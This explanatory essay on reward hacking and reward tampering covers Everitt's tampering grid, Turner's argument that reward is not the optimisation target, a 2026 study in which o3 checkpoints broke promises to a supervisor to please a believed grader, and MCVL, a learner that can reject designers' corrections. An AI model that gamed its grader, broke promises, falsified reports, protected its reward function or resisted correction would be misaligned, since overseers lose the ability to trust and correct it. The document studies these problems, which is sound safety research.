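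A learned model of reward or value can also replace the delivered reward. In one experiment, Opryshko and colleagues fitted a reward model to early data, froze it, and trained a learner on its predictions. The learner would not respond to later edits of the delivered reward. In five of seven tasks, it did as well as a learner trained on the intended reward. In a task called Absent Supervisor, it learned to hack and its true performance fell sharply. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. The learner had exploited errors in the frozen model, much as it might have exploited a faulty reward.

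A task is hardest to inspect when it was specified by past training, because nobody wrote down what that training specified. In CoinRun, researchers discovered the agent's habit of running right only when they moved the coin.

### What designers gain and what they lose

The main benefit of independence from the reward signal concerns reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses this term for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent might change the reward function or corrupt the information it receives. Exploiting a loophole in an intact reward function does not count as tampering.

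Their running example is a grid with one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. At each step, the reward is

w_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so the intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the weights start reversed, and two tiles in the grid let the agent flip them. If the agent passes a third tile, which represents the user, both weights change to their intended values.

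An ideal agent that maximises the reward it will observe flips the diamond weight so that both weights are +1, then collects everything. It receives 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. A controller that ignores reward has no such incentive to visit the tiles. But if it has learned to fetch rocks, correcting the weights does not change its behaviour.

When designers see a robot cutting through a flower bed, they can subtract points for it, and a reward-based learner will eventually change its route. A signature-based controller does not depend on reward, so designers have to correct it by supplying a better path. This requires them to know the right path, not just recognise a wrong one.

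The benefit also has limits. A planner that scores its plans against whatever target its memory will later hold could reach zero cost by overwriting that target with its own path. A system that still learns from reward may also have reason to control its reward even if it doesn't value reward. Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop its values from changing in ways it would not endorse.

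### Learning from reward and pursuing reward

In that essay, Alex Turner points out that reward can shape a system's behaviour without the system ever aiming for reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which are mostly about rubbish, such as "if there is a can ahead, grab it". If the robot later works out that the button causes this strengthening, then on Turner's account it has no particular reason to seize the button, because it has never been reinforced for thinking about it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into a system that no longer cleans up.

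One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that selection favours everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet most people do not aim for it. A second objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. The proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough, but a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

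Turner concedes that some people do seem to care about reward for its own sake, and expects advanced agents to have weaker, secondary values of this kind. A note added to the essay in 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not build a model of the environment. Turner also says that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, because such thinking would help in all of them, while a skill like picking up cans would help in only a few.

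The most serious reply develops that last point. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that working out what the grader will score highly helps a model get reward in almost any training environment. Language models also have an advantage over the robot, because they are trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and marks before reward training begins. Turner mentions pretrained language models but does not analyse them.

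Reward hacking alone does not settle the dispute. A model that rewrites unit tests may be pursuing the grader's approval, or it may have learned to make tests pass, which also correlates with reward.

A reward-edit test cannot settle the question either, because its outcome depends on whether the system is still learning from reward, not on what the system pursues. The table gives the expected response to an edit that changes which action is best, such as a reversal, if the test runs long enough and no system observes its reward directly.

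| System | Pursues reward | Response to the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The cleaning robot, still in training | No | Changes its behaviour |
| The cleaning robot, frozen | No | None |
| A language model that works for its grader's approval, still in training | Yes | Changes its behaviour |
| The same language model, frozen | Yes | None |

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can detect the frozen language model in the last row only by changing its beliefs about reward instead of the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published a test of this kind in July 2026. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's because it includes a model that wants approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding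 modification.

The researchers had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader prefers, say, one style of Python code. They then trained the model under test to predict this text. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preference, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

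In early trials, this was not enough. A model that learned that the grader liked a style often concluded that users or developers liked it too, so following the grader looked the same as serving users. The researchers therefore gave each model two sets of documents with opposing preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader wants feature f and the users want its opposite, and in the other copy's documents the two are reversed. The measure is

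gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the users want f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The tests set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. Other pairs did not include the grader. The three features tested were matters of taste, such as whether to build a list in one line or with a loop.

They first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the intended favourite in nearly every comparison, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They put this down to weak training, and the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

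The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run in all three pairs that included the grader. The gap in the other pairs stayed flat or changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints are just better at absorbing documents, although they might be better at absorbing documents about graders in particular. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed in the other two.

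Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of matters of taste. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while the leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. A second scenario, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

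Learning from the documents that the grader rewards honesty made the late checkpoint honest, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. These figures do not mean that the documents taught it to lie, because its rate of broken promises was already close to 87% before it saw any of them.

The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. For the Redwood models, it gives the average over the three pairs with the grader, on short Python tasks.

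| Comparison | Behaviour | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in the run | Breaking a promise | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before and after learning to cheat | Building lists in one line | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after learning to cheat | Building lists in one line | 2 | 15 |

The o3 copies received no reward during the evaluations and their weights did not change, so editing a reward could not have affected them. Yet a change in the late checkpoint's belief about reward shifted its rate of broken promises by 78 points. This is the clearest counterexample to the second step of the safety argument, because it shows that a system can be unaffected by its reward signal and still do whatever it thinks a faulty grader would score highly.

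The results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that released models go through. The results show that some reward-trained models act on beliefs about their grader, but not whether these models value approval for its own sake, which Turner doubts.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the finding on another model, Olmo 3, during ARENA, a training course in AI safety. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks mark the answers. These versions received opposing documents about the grader and another authority, but the increase in reward-seeking did not appear.

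This may mean that RLVR does not generally make models seek reward, or that Olmo 3 had too little RLVR to have that effect. The method may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* does report a related effect in the Olmo family, where about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter model remarked that it was being tested. But noticing a test is very different from acting to satisfy the grader.

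Evidence from inside models suggests a moderate effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as quoted in a reader's comment on the online summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being graded. The model's reward in training fell, so the representations had been helping it score. But the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and misbehaviour did not rise markedly.

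The belief test may not work for long. In the same discussion, one of the researchers expects that more capable models may detect fake documents.

### Agents that use their current reward function

Some designs keep reward in charge of behaviour but remove the motive to tamper with it. The oldest, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber (2007), is current-reward-function optimisation. A standard agent plans for the rewards that it will receive, which depend on the reward function in force at each future step. The alternative is an agent that, at step k, scores all future states with the function it has now:

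R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Here Sₖ₊₁ is the next state and Θₖ is the current settings of the reward function, such as the two weights in the grid. Changing the function later so that it gives higher rewards does not increase this sum.

However, the agent's later actions will follow whatever function is in force at the time. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current function, so that it keeps pursuing the same thing later. An agent can instead plan as if its current function will guide all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues work out what an ideal agent of each kind does in the grid. The rewards per step in the table come from their formula and apply once the agent has moved everything it wants into the goal area.

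| Agent | Behaviour | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will observe | Makes both weights +1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current function and ignores future changes | Passes the user on its way, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that protects its reward function scores lowest on the intended reward, because the function it protects is wrong. If the weights had been right from the start, protecting them would have helped against accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to guard the reward function or to let users change it. They also suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm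 that learns from the actions it actually takes, may take them into account.

The guarantees assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Swapping the weights without warning cannot distinguish the two designs that use the current function, because both agents change what they collect at their next decision. If the experimenter announces the swap and the agents can prevent it, only the one that foresees changes will try to. Testing whether a controller will accept correction therefore requires a trial in which the controller can foresee the edit and prevent it.

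A third approach treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible to find out. The agent can plan for future corrections, but if its assumptions about the user are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

### Making an agent indifferent to a change

The agent that ignores future changes uses a method from Orseau and Armstrong (2016), who wanted agents that neither resist nor seek interruption. Another way to achieve such indifference is to compensate the agent with a one-time reward when its reward function changes. This reward equals the return it could have expected under the old function minus the return it now expects under the new one.

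The controller in the earlier example had to choose between 5 now and 8 later. If it knew that an edit would halve the later reward to 4, it took the 5. With compensation, it receives 8 − 4 = 4 when the edit happens, so waiting is again worth 4 + 4 = 8 and it waits. Before the edit it acts as though no edit were coming, and afterwards it follows the new reward. It still depends on reward, because reversing the reward would change its behaviour.

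The compensating reward has to be accurate, because if the controller overestimates what it would have received under the old reward function, it gains from the edit and has a reason to bring one about. An indifferent controller also has no reason to keep the correction mechanism working, for example by repairing the user's switch if it breaks.

### Screening experience before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a working learner, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). It screens each new piece of experience, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It makes two copies of the learner, trains both for the same number of steps, and includes the new experience in the training of only one. Then it scores the two resulting policies with

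r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where each r̂ is a reward predicted by a learned model, and Q is the current estimate of everything after step n. Both stay frozen during the comparison. If the copy that used the new experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience and resets the environment. To save time, it usually runs the check only when the observed reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount.

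MCVL first needs data without hacking to learn what normal rewards look like. For four grid tasks, this data came from versions with the exploit removed. For three simulated robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the exploit.

In one grid task, the agent should keep moving a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious +5, and using it moves the box down. An ordinary Q-learning agent pursued the +5, while MCVL rejected the experiences that led there. When the researchers moved the +5 to a place where it did not conflict with the task, MCVL accepted every experience. Across all seven tasks, with ten runs each, the ordinary learners hacked the reward, while MCVL ended with true performance comparable to that of learners trained on the intended reward. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

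Without any initial training on clean data, MCVL hacked its reward like the ordinary learner, but 300 steps of such training were enough to prevent this in the box task. Checking the policy after a single update did not work reliably, because one update hardly changes behaviour. In a task where a bucket makes all tomatoes look watered, MCVL succeeded only when the researchers gave it a model of the environment that the bucket could not distort.

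Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the scores are always within ε of the true expected return, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The error ε is at most

ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in the predicted rewards and in Q, both measured against the intended reward. With γ = 0.9, n = 10, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_Q = 1, the bound is 1.0, so MCVL is certain to reject any loss greater than 2. If the clean data had accidentally included a spurious reward of 5, ε_R would be 5 and ε_Q could reach 50. The guarantee would then cover only losses greater than 100.

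The learned scores now specify the task, and MCVL rejects reward changes that lead to behavior they rate lower, even when the scores are wrong. Suppose it has learned that route A is worth 10 and route B is worth 8. The designers discover that A is dangerous and cut its reward to 2. The copy that learns from the new reward switches to B, but the frozen scores still rate B at 8 and A at 10, so MCVL rejects the correction. If the designers had doubled the reward for A instead, both copies would have stayed on A and MCVL would have accepted the new reward. Opryshko and colleagues did not test corrections, but they warn that badly calibrated initial scores can entrench bad preferences. To correct such a learner, the designers would have to retrain the scoring model.
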